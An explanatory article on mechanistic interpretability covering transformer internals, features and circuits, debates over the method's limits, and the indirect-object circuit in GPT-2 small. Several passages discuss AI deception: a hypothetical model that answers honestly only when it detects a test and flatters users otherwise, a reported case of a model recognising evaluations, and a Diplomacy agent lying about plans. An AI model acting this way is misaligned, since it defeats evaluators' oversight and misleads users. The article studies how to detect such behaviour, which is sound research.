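# Mechanistic interpretability: finding circuits in neural networks, and the limits of circuits as a general method

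## What mechanistic interpretability tries to do

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers record the numbers that pass through a network, change some to see what happens, and try to explain in human terms what each part contributes. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the name for work on image classifiers that began to appear in 2020. Researchers now mostly study language models.

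The field exists because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations containing adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. Engineers choose the arrangement of the operations and a training objective, which for a language model is at first to predict the next piece of text. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights in small steps, each in a direction that reduces the error. Nobody writes the procedure that the finished network uses to tell a dog from a cat or complete a sentence, and training doesn't produce a description of it.

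### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned during training. The model then keeps one running vector for each position in the text, which researchers call the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and layers pass information to one another by reading from it and adding to it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

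Each layer makes two additions to the stream. The first comes from its attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. A head computes a vector (the query) from the stream at the current position and compares it with a vector (the key) from each position it can draw on. It turns the match scores into proportions that sum to one, uses them to average another vector (the value) from each position, and adds a transformed version of the result to the stream at the current position. The queries and keys therefore determine where a head takes information from, and a separate set of weights determines what it copies. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs add up, so a researcher can examine them one at a time.

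The second addition comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which processes each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function, which in the original transformer turns negative values into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The layer multiplies each neuron's activation by a fixed vector for that neuron and adds the product to the stream. Researchers also use "activation" for any number or vector that the network computes internally while processing an input.

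Let h₀ be the starting vector at some position, aₖ the summed output of the attention heads in layer k, and mₖ the output of that layer's MLP. After n layers the residual stream at that position is

hₙ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + aₙ + mₙ

To make its prediction, the model multiplies hₙ by a second table, which holds one output vector for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a score, its logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Because the multiplication is linear, the logit of a token t with output vector uₜ is a sum too:

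logit(t) = uₜ·h₀ + uₜ·a₁ + uₜ·m₁ + … + uₜ·aₙ + uₜ·mₙ

(Both formulas omit layer normalisation, a rescaling step that researchers can mostly fold into the neighbouring weights, apart from a factor that varies with the input.)

This additive structure makes transformers easier to analyze, since each head and MLP layer makes its own contribution to the final logit. But later contributions depend on earlier ones. The output of the MLP in layer 7 depends on everything that earlier components have added to the residual stream, so a head in layer 2 can matter a great deal while contributing almost nothing to the logit directly.

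The first term, uₜ·h₀, is the simplest to interpret. It bypasses every layer and depends only on the current token, so it can only capture which tokens tend to follow that one. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" after "Barack". Any effect of earlier tokens on the prediction has to come through attention heads.

### Features, circuits and polysemantic neurons

Anyone who has the weights can do all of this arithmetic exactly, but the arithmetic doesn't explain what the numbers represent. The basic term in such an explanation is "feature", which means a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. A direction is a particular combination of neurons or, in the simplest case, a single neuron.

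In *Zoom In*, the essay that set out the circuits programme, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found many such cases in InceptionV1, an image classifier, including a neuron in its later middle layers that responds to cars. For text, Barez and colleagues describe the conditions a neuron would have to meet to stand for the word "blue". Its activation would be high wherever the word appears and close to zero elsewhere, and raising or lowering the activation would shift the model's output towards or away from blue-related things. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a neuron could track the word reliably without the rest of the network using it.

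A circuit is a set of internal parts and connections that together produce a given behaviour. In *Zoom In*, the parts are features and the connections are the weights between them. The car neuron responds to window features in the upper part of its field of view and wheel features in the lower part, so someone who already knows what the earlier features represent can see from the weights how the neuron detects a car. In a transformer, the parts may also be attention heads or whole MLP layers, which influence one another through the residual stream. A much-studied example in text is a pair of attention heads that continues a repeated pattern, such as by predicting "B" after "ABABA". The second head in the pair is called an induction head.

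Other neurons are harder to label. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these share some subtle visual property, Olah and colleagues generated images that strongly activate the neuron. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, each clearly recognisable. A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is polysemantic. Such neurons are a serious obstacle to reading circuits from weights, because a single weight connecting two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relations between those meanings. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

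Researchers have not settled on a definition of "feature". Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), admits to having no satisfying one. Counting any function of the input would make "car or cat" as good a feature as "car", while counting only properties that people can articulate would exclude anything a network represents that humans have no concept for. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use the word both for the thing inside the network (a neuron or direction) and for the property it represents (a curve, a positive sentiment). Evidence about which directions a network uses need not settle which properties it represents, or vice versa.

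### The three claims the programme began with

*Zoom In* opened the circuits programme with three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features into circuits.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks (universality).

Olah and colleagues added to the first two claims that people can rigorously study and understand what those claims describe. They called all three claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them with Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839. Two of Schwann's claims are still part of modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

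Olah and colleagues offered uneven support for features and circuits. Their evidence for features came from thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, and they acknowledged that many colleagues remained unconvinced. A neuron that seems to detect dogs, for example, might only detect a fur texture that usually comes with dogs. For circuits they had several worked examples, and the clearest was the set of neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves. A 5×5 grid of weights links an early, crude curve detector to a later and better one. The positive weights trace out the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them, while early detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit the later neuron. Olah and colleagues understood this well enough to set the weights of a replacement by hand, and it behaved much like the original, although many smaller weights in the real network had no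 known role.

Olah and colleagues described their evidence for universality, the third claim, as anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors, and neurons that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse detail, in several image models with different architectures. These are low-level visual features, and they did not know whether such features were typical. Circuits research could continue if universality proved false, but it would look quite different. If universality holds in a strong form, researchers can compile something like a periodic table of features and use it across models. If it mostly fails, they have to study a few important models one by one and start again when developers replace them.

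### The comparison with a compiled program

Researchers often compare mechanistic interpretability to reverse engineering software. A compiler translates a programmer's source code into a binary that a processor can run but a person can hardly read. A reverse engineer who has only the binary tries to recover a readable version. Elhage and colleagues defined mechanistic interpretability in these terms in 2021, and Olah later spelled out the parallel: the weights correspond to the binary, the network architecture to the processor, activations to the contents of memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable.

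Nobody could test a program on every possible input, because the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. But a reverse engineer can sometimes work out what the program would do on all of them from its code, which is a finite description of its behaviour. A network's weights are also a finite description of its behaviour. Olah also concludes from the comparison that reverse engineering a network should be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large and complicated program.

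The analogy with reverse engineering software is looser in other respects. A reverse engineer also has no variable names, but can usually tell where one variable in memory ends and the next begins, partly because hardware makes it efficient to group information into bytes. Some network layers similarly tend to line features up with individual neurons, but the many polysemantic neurons are evidence that this often fails. When it does, the researcher has to find the variables before working out what they mean.

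Neural networks also differ from compiled programs in a way that better techniques would not change. A compiled program has source code that somebody wrote, so reverse engineering it has a correct answer, at least in principle. A neural network has no such source code, and there may not be one best way to divide it up. A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned list. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that these features are not a unique decomposition of the model's activity. Williams and colleagues think researchers should expect this. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without supposing that one of these levels is the true one. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition of a network by how well it helps people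 explain, predict and change what the network does. That standard is reasonable, but it gives up the idea that the weights contain source code to be recovered.

### What counts as mechanistic

Behavioural testing and input attribution, two more familiar ways of studying a model, do not explain its internal computation. Behavioural testing, which includes benchmarks and deliberate attempts to provoke bad outputs, compares inputs with outputs, so it cannot distinguish two models that agree on every test but compute their answers differently. Input attribution scores each word or pixel by its influence on the output, as in saliency maps that highlight parts of a photograph, but does not show what the network did with that input. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Olah chose the word "mechanistic" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods, which then dominated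 interpretability in computer vision but were attracting growing doubt. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that some attribution methods are insensitive to the model's weights, which is surprising for methods meant to explain the model.

The line between behaviour and mechanism is not completely sharp. Williams and colleagues argue that the pattern of a model's mistakes, especially on unusual inputs, can help show which algorithm it is running. Conversely, a claim about an internal part explains little until someone shows that the part affects the output.

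"Mechanistic interpretability" now has a narrow sense and a wide one. In the narrow sense, it means finding the causal steps inside a network that lead from input to output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, requires a mechanistic explanation to be "localized, compositional, predictive on new examples, and testable by interventions", and adds that any such explanation is relative to a particular behaviour and range of examples. Barez and colleagues similarly require the work to engage with the model's internals and to establish cause and effect by intervening on them. Some researchers also require a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that induction heads would fail that test because they explain only part of the path. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, write that the field aims to fully specify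 a network's computation, possibly as explicitly as pseudocode.

In the wide sense, the term covers any study of a model's internals. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, defines the field as "the study of how neural networks function". According to the forum post *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?*, researchers once used the term for reverse engineering but now apply it to any use of weights or activations to understand behaviour, and call the older project "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability. One commenter there objects that it is perverse to call work mechanistic when it has nothing to do with mechanisms. Williams and colleagues also adopt what they call a broader usage, which includes earlier and parallel research on language and vision by people outside the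 community that grew up around Olah's work. They still define the field by its search for causal mechanisms.

The sense in which a study counts as mechanistic interpretability affects what a reader may conclude from it. Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads some property from a model's activations, and it succeeds. This is mechanistic interpretability in the wide sense, but it shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. If the researcher then alters the activations along the direction the probe found, and the model's output changes as predicted, the work begins to meet the narrow standard too.

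## Why researchers want to know the mechanism and not only the behaviour

Testing what a model does usually costs less than working out how it does it, and for many purposes testing is enough. The argument for looking inside starts from what tests leave undecided:

1. Two networks can give the same output on every input that anyone has tested, yet compute it in different ways.
2. Networks that compute in different ways can give different outputs on inputs that nobody has tested.
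3. Evidence from inside a network can show which computation it performs.
4. Such evidence can therefore justify beliefs about untested inputs that test results alone cannot.

In a hypothetical example, a company asks two language models the same 1,000 factual questions to test whether they answer honestly, and both answer every question correctly. Model A works out which answer is most likely to be true and gives it. Model B does that only when the prompt looks like a test, and otherwise gives whichever answer the user seems to want. All 1,000 questions look like test questions, so their answers are identical. Their answers differ only after release, such as when a user hoping for approval asks whether a bad business plan is good and Model B answers yes.

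Suppose a researcher has one of these models and doesn't know which. By Bayes' rule, new evidence changes the odds like this:

odds on B after = odds on B before × P(evidence | B) / P(evidence | A)

Both models are equally likely to get a full score, so the fraction equals one and the odds don't change. Another thousand questions of the same kind wouldn't help. But the researcher can also search the activations for a direction that tracks whether the prompt looks like a test, alter it, and see whether the answers change. Suppose this gives a positive result 60% of the time if the model is B and 5% of the time if it is A. A positive result then multiplies the odds on B by 12, so someone who started at even odds should be 92% sure that the model is B. A negative result is weaker evidence, because the search misses B 40% of the time. It multiplies the odds on A by about 2.4 (0.95 divided by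 0.4), so the same person should be only 70% sure that the model is A.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's work at Google DeepMind, Neel Nanda describes Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The model scored 0% misaligned, but it had recognised that it was being tested. Researchers compared its activations on prompts like "you're in a test" with those on prompts like "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted the difference while the model ran. The model then seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, which made them usable again. Nanda adds that the field's attempts at near-complete reverse engineering did not help here. The case therefore supports looking inside a model, but the researchers did not need to know the circuit.

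Not every difference in mechanism matters. Two sorting programs can use different methods and return the same list for every input, and someone who only wants to predict the list needn't know which one is running. The argument for knowing the mechanism is strong when different mechanisms would produce different outputs on inputs that matter, and when waiting to see those outputs would be harmful.

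### What practitioners hope to gain

In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Nanda discussed an AI system that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. If the system proposes a joint invasion of Germany but does not plan to take part, its message looks the same as a sincere one. Nanda argued that someone who studies only the messages may fail to detect the deception, while someone who can credibly claim to understand the computation behind them must have noticed it. In Diplomacy, the other players discover the lie in the next round of moves, but people might discover a more powerful system's deception only after it had caused harm.

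Nanda described his standard for understanding a network as extremely high. It requires knowing the algorithm that turns the input into a series of intermediate results and then into an output. His reason was also scientific, since neural networks are complex and he thought it very hard to make progress on a complex system without something "you actually understand that you can build off of".

How useful mechanistic interpretability becomes depends on how much work it takes. Nanda would call it reasonably useful if a large team could spend two years on a single system, trying hard to find signs of misalignment. It would be better if researchers could get a fair idea within a day of whether a system is deceptive. Better still, alignment researchers could run automated checks on their own techniques, or developers could build a measure of the model's internals into training and adjust the weights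 to improve that measure.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argues for full understanding by comparing it to using a debugger. A programmer with a faulty program can add print statements, which display the values of chosen variables as the program runs. Each run gives only a little information, and the pieces may add up to a misleading picture. A debugger lets the programmer pause the program and inspect its whole state. According to Gao, people who switch to a debugger suddenly notice many wrong assumptions they didn't know they were making. Behavioural tests, like print statements, give partial information that can mislead, particularly when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour. Researchers still hope to build the equivalent of a debugger for neural networks, and Gao concedes that every existing interpretability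 technique scores zero on the strictest measures anyone has devised.

Gao's other argument is about future models, which will probably differ a great deal from present ones. Suppose developers find a training method that makes today's models honest. Unless they know why it works, they can't tell when it will stop working, just as someone who fixes a program by toggling vaguely relevant settings can't tell when the fault will return. Knowing why would let them judge which changes to a model would break the method, and perhaps get a warning before it fails.

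This is a good reason to want explanations, provided they still apply to the new model. Nanda expects some findings to last longer than others. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that models will probably keep representing concepts as directions even as architectures change. But he would not be surprised if a reasoning model represented deception quite differently from an ordinary language model.

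A commenter on Gao's post worries that training against any such measure, as at the top level of Nanda's scale, rewards the model for hiding what the measure detects. The commenter thinks deeper understanding may hold up better because it lets developers correct the cause of a problem.

### How researchers fool themselves

An explanation can feel convincing and still be wrong, as people in the field often point out. "It's so, so easy to trick yourself," Nanda told The Inside View in *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Two years later, he told 80,000 Hours that any result has countless possible explanations, and that a researcher can easily think of one, get attached to it and take the next result as confirmation.

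Nanda's own work is an example. He and his co-authors tried to explain how small networks learn a type of mathematical operation, and found what looked like good evidence for their hypothesis. Follow-up work showed that parts of it were wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe the result in *Evaluating Explanations* as two apparently valid explanations of the same model that contradict each other. They think the field needs agreed criteria for choosing between such explanations, because without them researchers must either suspend judgement or go by taste.

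In a better-known example, researchers in David Bau's group edited a fact in a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Asked how to get to the tower, the model then gave directions to Rome, which suggested that the edit had replaced the stored fact. But as Nanda explained to 80,000 Hours, the model would behave the same way if the old fact were still there and the edit had added a much stronger one that overrode it. A prompt like "I love the Eiffel Tower. What city was Barack Obama born in?" can help distinguish the two explanations. The edited model answers Rome, as one would expect if the new fact was overriding everything else. This matters for safety because a developer may believe they have removed dangerous knowledge from a model when they have only suppressed it.

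Here a behavioural test settled a question about mechanism, but nobody would have thought to ask about Obama in the same prompt as the Eiffel Tower without some idea of how the edit might work. Even a rough hypothesis about a model's internals can suggest which outputs to check.

Nanda's advice for avoiding self-deception is mostly ordinary scientific discipline. Researchers should start with more than one hypothesis, look for experiments that would disprove their favourite, and compare every impressive number with the result of a random shuffle. He insists that there is a fact about what each model has learned, but nobody has the correct answers to check against. If a model says something false, a researcher may be unable to establish independently whether it was deceiving the user or was mistaken.

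### Objections from complexity

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubts that explanations of the kind Gao wants exist. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he compares AI models to weather, organisms and minds, whose behaviour comes from countless weak interactions. Meteorologists don't forecast by tracing every molecule. A person can keep perhaps a paragraph of explanation in mind, but an advanced model's weights take up terabytes. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, he argues, developers could probably have used a far smaller model.

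Hendrycks accepts that a shorter account can keep the main patterns, but it loses the many unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and those are often the dangerous ones. He also calls the returns on more than a decade of research "roughly nonexistent", and would rather start from patterns of activity across many neurons.

Nanda disputes this verdict on the field's record. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a language model and asked several teams to find it. Most succeeded, and a team with a sparse autoencoder finished first. The comparison of sizes shows that no paragraph can describe the whole model, but a particular question, such as whether the model checks for signs that it is being tested, may still have a short answer.

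The loss of unusual cases is harder to answer. Researchers often measure an explanation by how much of the model's performance remains when they replace the real computation with the explained one. The bottom of the scale is a crude baseline, such as replacing the computation with its average output. A mechanism that operates on one prompt in a million contributes almost nothing to average performance, so an explanation can omit it and still score well. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue between Nanda and several sceptics, centres on this problem.

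The sceptics point out that GPT-2 Small, a weak early model, already achieves most of the improvement from such a baseline to GPT-4. An explanation that recovered 90% of GPT-4's performance might therefore cover only abilities that a much weaker, harmless model also has. One sceptic roughly estimates that losing just over 2% would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5. The best explanation Nanda could offer of one attention head on ordinary text recovered 77%, or 30–40% in a stricter version.

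Nanda replies that GPT-4 improves on GPT-3.5 by getting a few crucial things right, not by being slightly better everywhere, and that researchers could study those things directly. He admits that he would be notably less optimistic if useful explanations had to reach 99%. His reply supports choosing targets carefully, but the overall percentage is still a poor measure, because an explanation can score high and leave out the parts that matter.

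A commenter on Gao's post asks what full understanding of a model would let anyone do. If it means that one person could answer any question about the model, that person would have to hold more detail in mind than any human can. Someone with plenty of time might look up only the details relevant to each question, but they could trust the answer only if no hidden structure elsewhere in the network overturned it. Ruling that out requires knowing the rest of the network.

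That leaves answers with good support but no proof. The commenter used to be more hopeful about getting these, but now thinks that features of real networks, such as self-repair, make it hard. Nanda gave an example of self-repair on AXRP. An attention head in GPT-2 Small that mattered a great deal to one task looked unimportant when researchers deleted it, because a head in the next layer took over its function.

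Nanda raises the problem of hidden structure in his 2025 post *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. When a search for deception finds nothing, he asks, "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" The negative result in the invented example has this weakness, since the search overlooked model B's test check 40% of the time. One reader suggests that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Nanda thinks this might work under a stricter definition of "understand" than researchers now use, but doubts that anyone can meet that standard. Another reader estimates that existing explanations account for 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that they cover.

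Gao and the commenter who raised the objection agree more about what researchers should do next than their arguments suggest. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible but defends trying for it because success would be very valuable. The commenter still wants people to pursue most of this research, partly because much of it seems likely to apply to very different AI systems.

An older objection is that no amount of internal detail would let researchers predict a system's behaviour. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum post from 2022, bases this objection on computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if no simplified model can predict its future state, so the only way to find out is to let it run. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position far into the future, but ecologists can't predict a forest tree by tree, although they can say roughly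 which species it will contain. The post argues that advanced AI acting in a complex environment is likely to resemble the forest. It also cites the Human Brain Project, which spent $1.6 billion and, by the post's account, made only marginal progress towards a causal model of the brain.

The replies beneath the post are persuasive on the main point. Nobody can predict each move of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, without running it, but anyone who roughly understands how it works can predict that it will win. Whether a model is deceptive is a similarly broad question. Another commenter says that the argument "proves much too much", because people usefully predict one another from goals and habits even though human brains are at least as complicated. Running a model and watching it is also a poor substitute for understanding it when the worry is betrayal, because the observer has to give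 the model a real chance to betray someone.

The author agrees that coarse predictions are possible and retreats to the narrower claim that predictions of intent from internal data rest on assumptions that may fail in an unfamiliar environment. This is true of interpretability, as of most sciences. Researchers have to find out by experiment how often the assumptions fail, because they can't infer it from irreducibility.

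Interpretability researchers can read every weight and activation exactly, copy the network, and repeat an experiment with one number changed, none of which neuroscientists can do with a brain. But a commenter on Nanda's 2025 post, who has worked in neuroscience, thinks that better access won't remove the deeper difficulties, which also held neuroscience back.

### Nanda's change of view

When Nanda entered the field, he thought researchers would probably fail to understand everything important in a model, but that success would matter enough to justify trying. By 2025, he told 80,000 Hours, he had gone from seeing a low chance of "an incredibly big deal" to a high chance of a medium one. His team at Google DeepMind changed direction accordingly.

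Researchers trying to find a mechanism often don't know what they are looking for, and can get badly confused if they expect the wrong algorithm. Superposition is another obstacle, because methods for separating the overlapping features give only noisy approximations. A direction that seems to represent refusal will be the true direction plus some error. This is accurate enough to predict refusals, but not for very precise work.

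Models also do many things at once. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, a model probably looks up the fact, but it may also favour "basketball" because "Jordan" appeared, because basketball is a common sport, and because the conversation is in English. A full explanation would include every such influence. Nanda compares this to knowing that a man is speaking 1% faster than usual because he slept half an hour less.

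He no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, and he doesn't expect any other method to do so. He compares the demand to asking for a guarantee that a particular person will never betray anyone. The argument from mechanism still holds in a weaker form, because evidence from inside a model can shift the odds between model A and model B even when it can't settle the question.

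### What an explanation must do to justify belief

An explanation that justifies belief about untested inputs has to predict more than the data that inspired it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw a distinction here from the philosophy of science. Let E be an explanation, x_T the observations that researchers fitted it to, and x_I the observations that they made afterwards. They define

accuracy = P(x_T | E)

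fruitfulness = P(x_I | E)

so that accuracy is the probability E gives to the old observations and fruitfulness the probability it gives to the new ones. "This model answers honestly" has perfect accuracy for model B on the 1,000 test questions. Its fruitfulness is poor once real users arrive.

A researcher could save the claim by adding an exception for business plans, then another for poetry, and so on. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also want explanations to be hard to vary, an idea they take from the physicist David Deutsch. They count an explanation as hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

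log P(x_T | E) − k(E)

where k(E) measures the explanation's complexity. At such a point, no small edit improves the fit by more than it adds in complexity. The formula leaves a good deal open, because different measures of complexity can rank the same explanations differently, and the field has not agreed on one.

The explanation should also still hold when researchers intervene on the model, as the narrow sense of "mechanistic" requires. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish matching a model's outputs from matching its mechanism. An explanation matches the mechanism to the extent that its intermediate steps agree with the model's activations at each layer. Under the demanding test they adopt, an activation represents something only if a researcher can make the model mistaken about it. If a direction in model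 B represents "this is a test", adding it to the model's activations during an ordinary conversation should make the model start answering honestly.

By these standards, Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that circuit explanations do well on falsifiability and on identifying causes. These explanations do poorly on unification, because researchers usually explain one behaviour at a time and seldom ask how its circuit relates to others. There are also few general laws for predicting which circuits a new network will contain.

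Finally, a person has to be able to understand the explanation. A complete list of a network's weights would predict every output, but a person could not understand it as an explanation. How much detail an explanation needs depends on its use. A guarantee about a safety-critical system requires more precision than routine monitoring.

Researchers do not know whether the important parts of advanced models have explanations that humans can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the view that they do "explanatory optimism". They say the whole field depends on at least a weak form of this view, but they offer no argument that it is true. The alternative is that models rely on alien concepts, which no human could grasp even with good teaching.

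In one encouraging result, researchers extracted a strategic chess concept from AlphaZero that grandmasters, including former world champions, didn't have, and taught it to them with a set of selected positions. Nanda, who described the study to 80,000 Hours, knew of no other case where people had learned superhuman knowledge from a network this way, and thought chess was probably easier than most subjects.

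## How a circuit is found

Most circuit studies follow the same three steps, described by Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Researchers first choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that produce it and a number that measures it. They then decide how finely to divide the network, for instance into attention heads and MLP layers or into single neurons. Finally, they run a long series of experiments on the internal activations and discard every part and connection that makes no difference.

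The classic example is a circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues found by hand in GPT-2 small (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). The model has only 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, but researchers still use the circuit to try out new methods.

### The task, the measure and the altered prompts

The task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the last clause, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues chose it partly because a simple rule solves it: give the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates and a list of 100 names. Every name was a single token, so the words of a template stayed in the same positions across prompts.

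The main measure was the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the model scored the right name higher in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The probability of the right name averaged only 49%, because many other words could come next. The logit difference measures only the choice between the two names.

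The choice of measure can change which parts of the model appear important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared two measures, probability and logit difference, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. The MLP layers at the last token of the subject's name looked much more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

The experiments also need altered prompts, which keep everything about the original except the information under study. Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name occurs twice and there is no single right answer.

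The choice of altered prompt partly defines the task. In *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) give the example of an altered prompt that replaces one name with a random one. The experiment then tests what makes the model prefer the right name to a random name, which is a different question. Good pairs of original and altered prompts are also laborious to write for less regular tasks. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, this has largely confined the work to a few standard tasks.

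### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest experiment is ablation, in which a researcher replaces a part's activation with a neutral value and sees what changes. Setting the activation to zero can do damage unrelated to the task, because later parts of the network may depend on the part's average output. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros, so they used each head's average activation over the altered prompts instead. An average over the original prompts would have removed too little, because every original prompt repeats a name and the average would still encode that repetition.

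Activation patching uses an activation from one particular prompt. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs of the model. The first run processes the original prompt and the second the altered one, and the researcher saves the activations. The third repeats one of these runs with a single activation copied in from the other. To compare results across prompts, researchers often rescale the measure:

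patching effect = (patched − altered) / (original − altered)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the original prompt and −1 on the altered one. A researcher runs the altered prompt again, copies in one head's activation from the original run, and gets a logit difference of 2. The effect is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75, so this one activation restores three quarters of the lost logit difference. A score of 0 would mean it restored none of the loss, and 1 would mean all of it. The scores of different heads need not add up to 1, because if one head passes its information to another, restoring either of them may restore most of the loss.

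Copying an activation from the original run into the altered one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) illustrates the difference with a small circuit that recognises the phrase "Nobel Peace". An attention head brings information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds only if both words are present. Disrupting either word, the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour, so all four are necessary. But restoring one word has no effect while the other is missing, and only the neuron is sufficient by itself, so a researcher who ran only the restoring experiment would find the neuron and miss the other three parts.

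When either of two parts can do the job alone, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but disrupting only one doesn't change it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects to calling a patched set of parts "the" mechanism, because a successful patch doesn't rule out that other parts would have worked equally well.

### Tracing the circuit from the answer back to the names

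Wang and colleagues focused on attention heads because only these move information between positions. They began with heads that affect the logits directly and worked backwards. Ordinary patching can't isolate a direct effect, because changing an activation also changes everything computed from it. To isolate it, they introduced path patching, which changes what one component receives from another and leaves the other connections between heads unchanged.

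To find out how head A affects the query of a later head B, the researchers ran the original prompt but replaced A's output with its output on the altered prompt, keeping every other head frozen at its original output. They recorded the query that B would compute from this. Then they ran the original prompt again, replacing only B's query with the recorded one. The fall in the logit difference measured how much the connection from A to B's query mattered.

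Three heads near the end of the network raised the logit difference directly. At the last word of the prompt, they took an average of 59% of their information from "Mary". Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. To check this, they used the weights to calculate what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads name movers.

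Wang and colleagues next used path patching to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". They found four earlier heads that influence the name movers' queries and called them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject. At the last word of the prompt, these heads take information mainly from the second "John", and their output reduces the name movers' attention to the first "John".

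The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name to avoid or the position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in outputs from prompts where only the names or only the positions had changed. A simple sum described the results well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

P is 1 when the position information is original and −1 when it is reversed. T is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Position matters more than identity. When both were reversed, the measured value was −3.16, compared with the formula's prediction of −3.30. The model then preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

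The position information comes from heads that operate at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend from there to the earlier occurrence of the same word. Induction heads get a similar result in two stages. A previous-token head first copies information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went". The induction head at the second "John" then uses that information to find "went". Induction heads normally help continue a repeated pattern, but in this circuit their output marks where the first "John" is.

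Together, the heads carry out a procedure with three steps:

1. Identify the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that remains.

The full circuit has 26 heads of seven types.

| Type of head | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copies information about the first "John" to the next word |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Marks the second "John" as a repeat and records where the first one is |
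| Induction | 4 | Does the same with the help of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copies "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly takes over when researchers disable the name movers |

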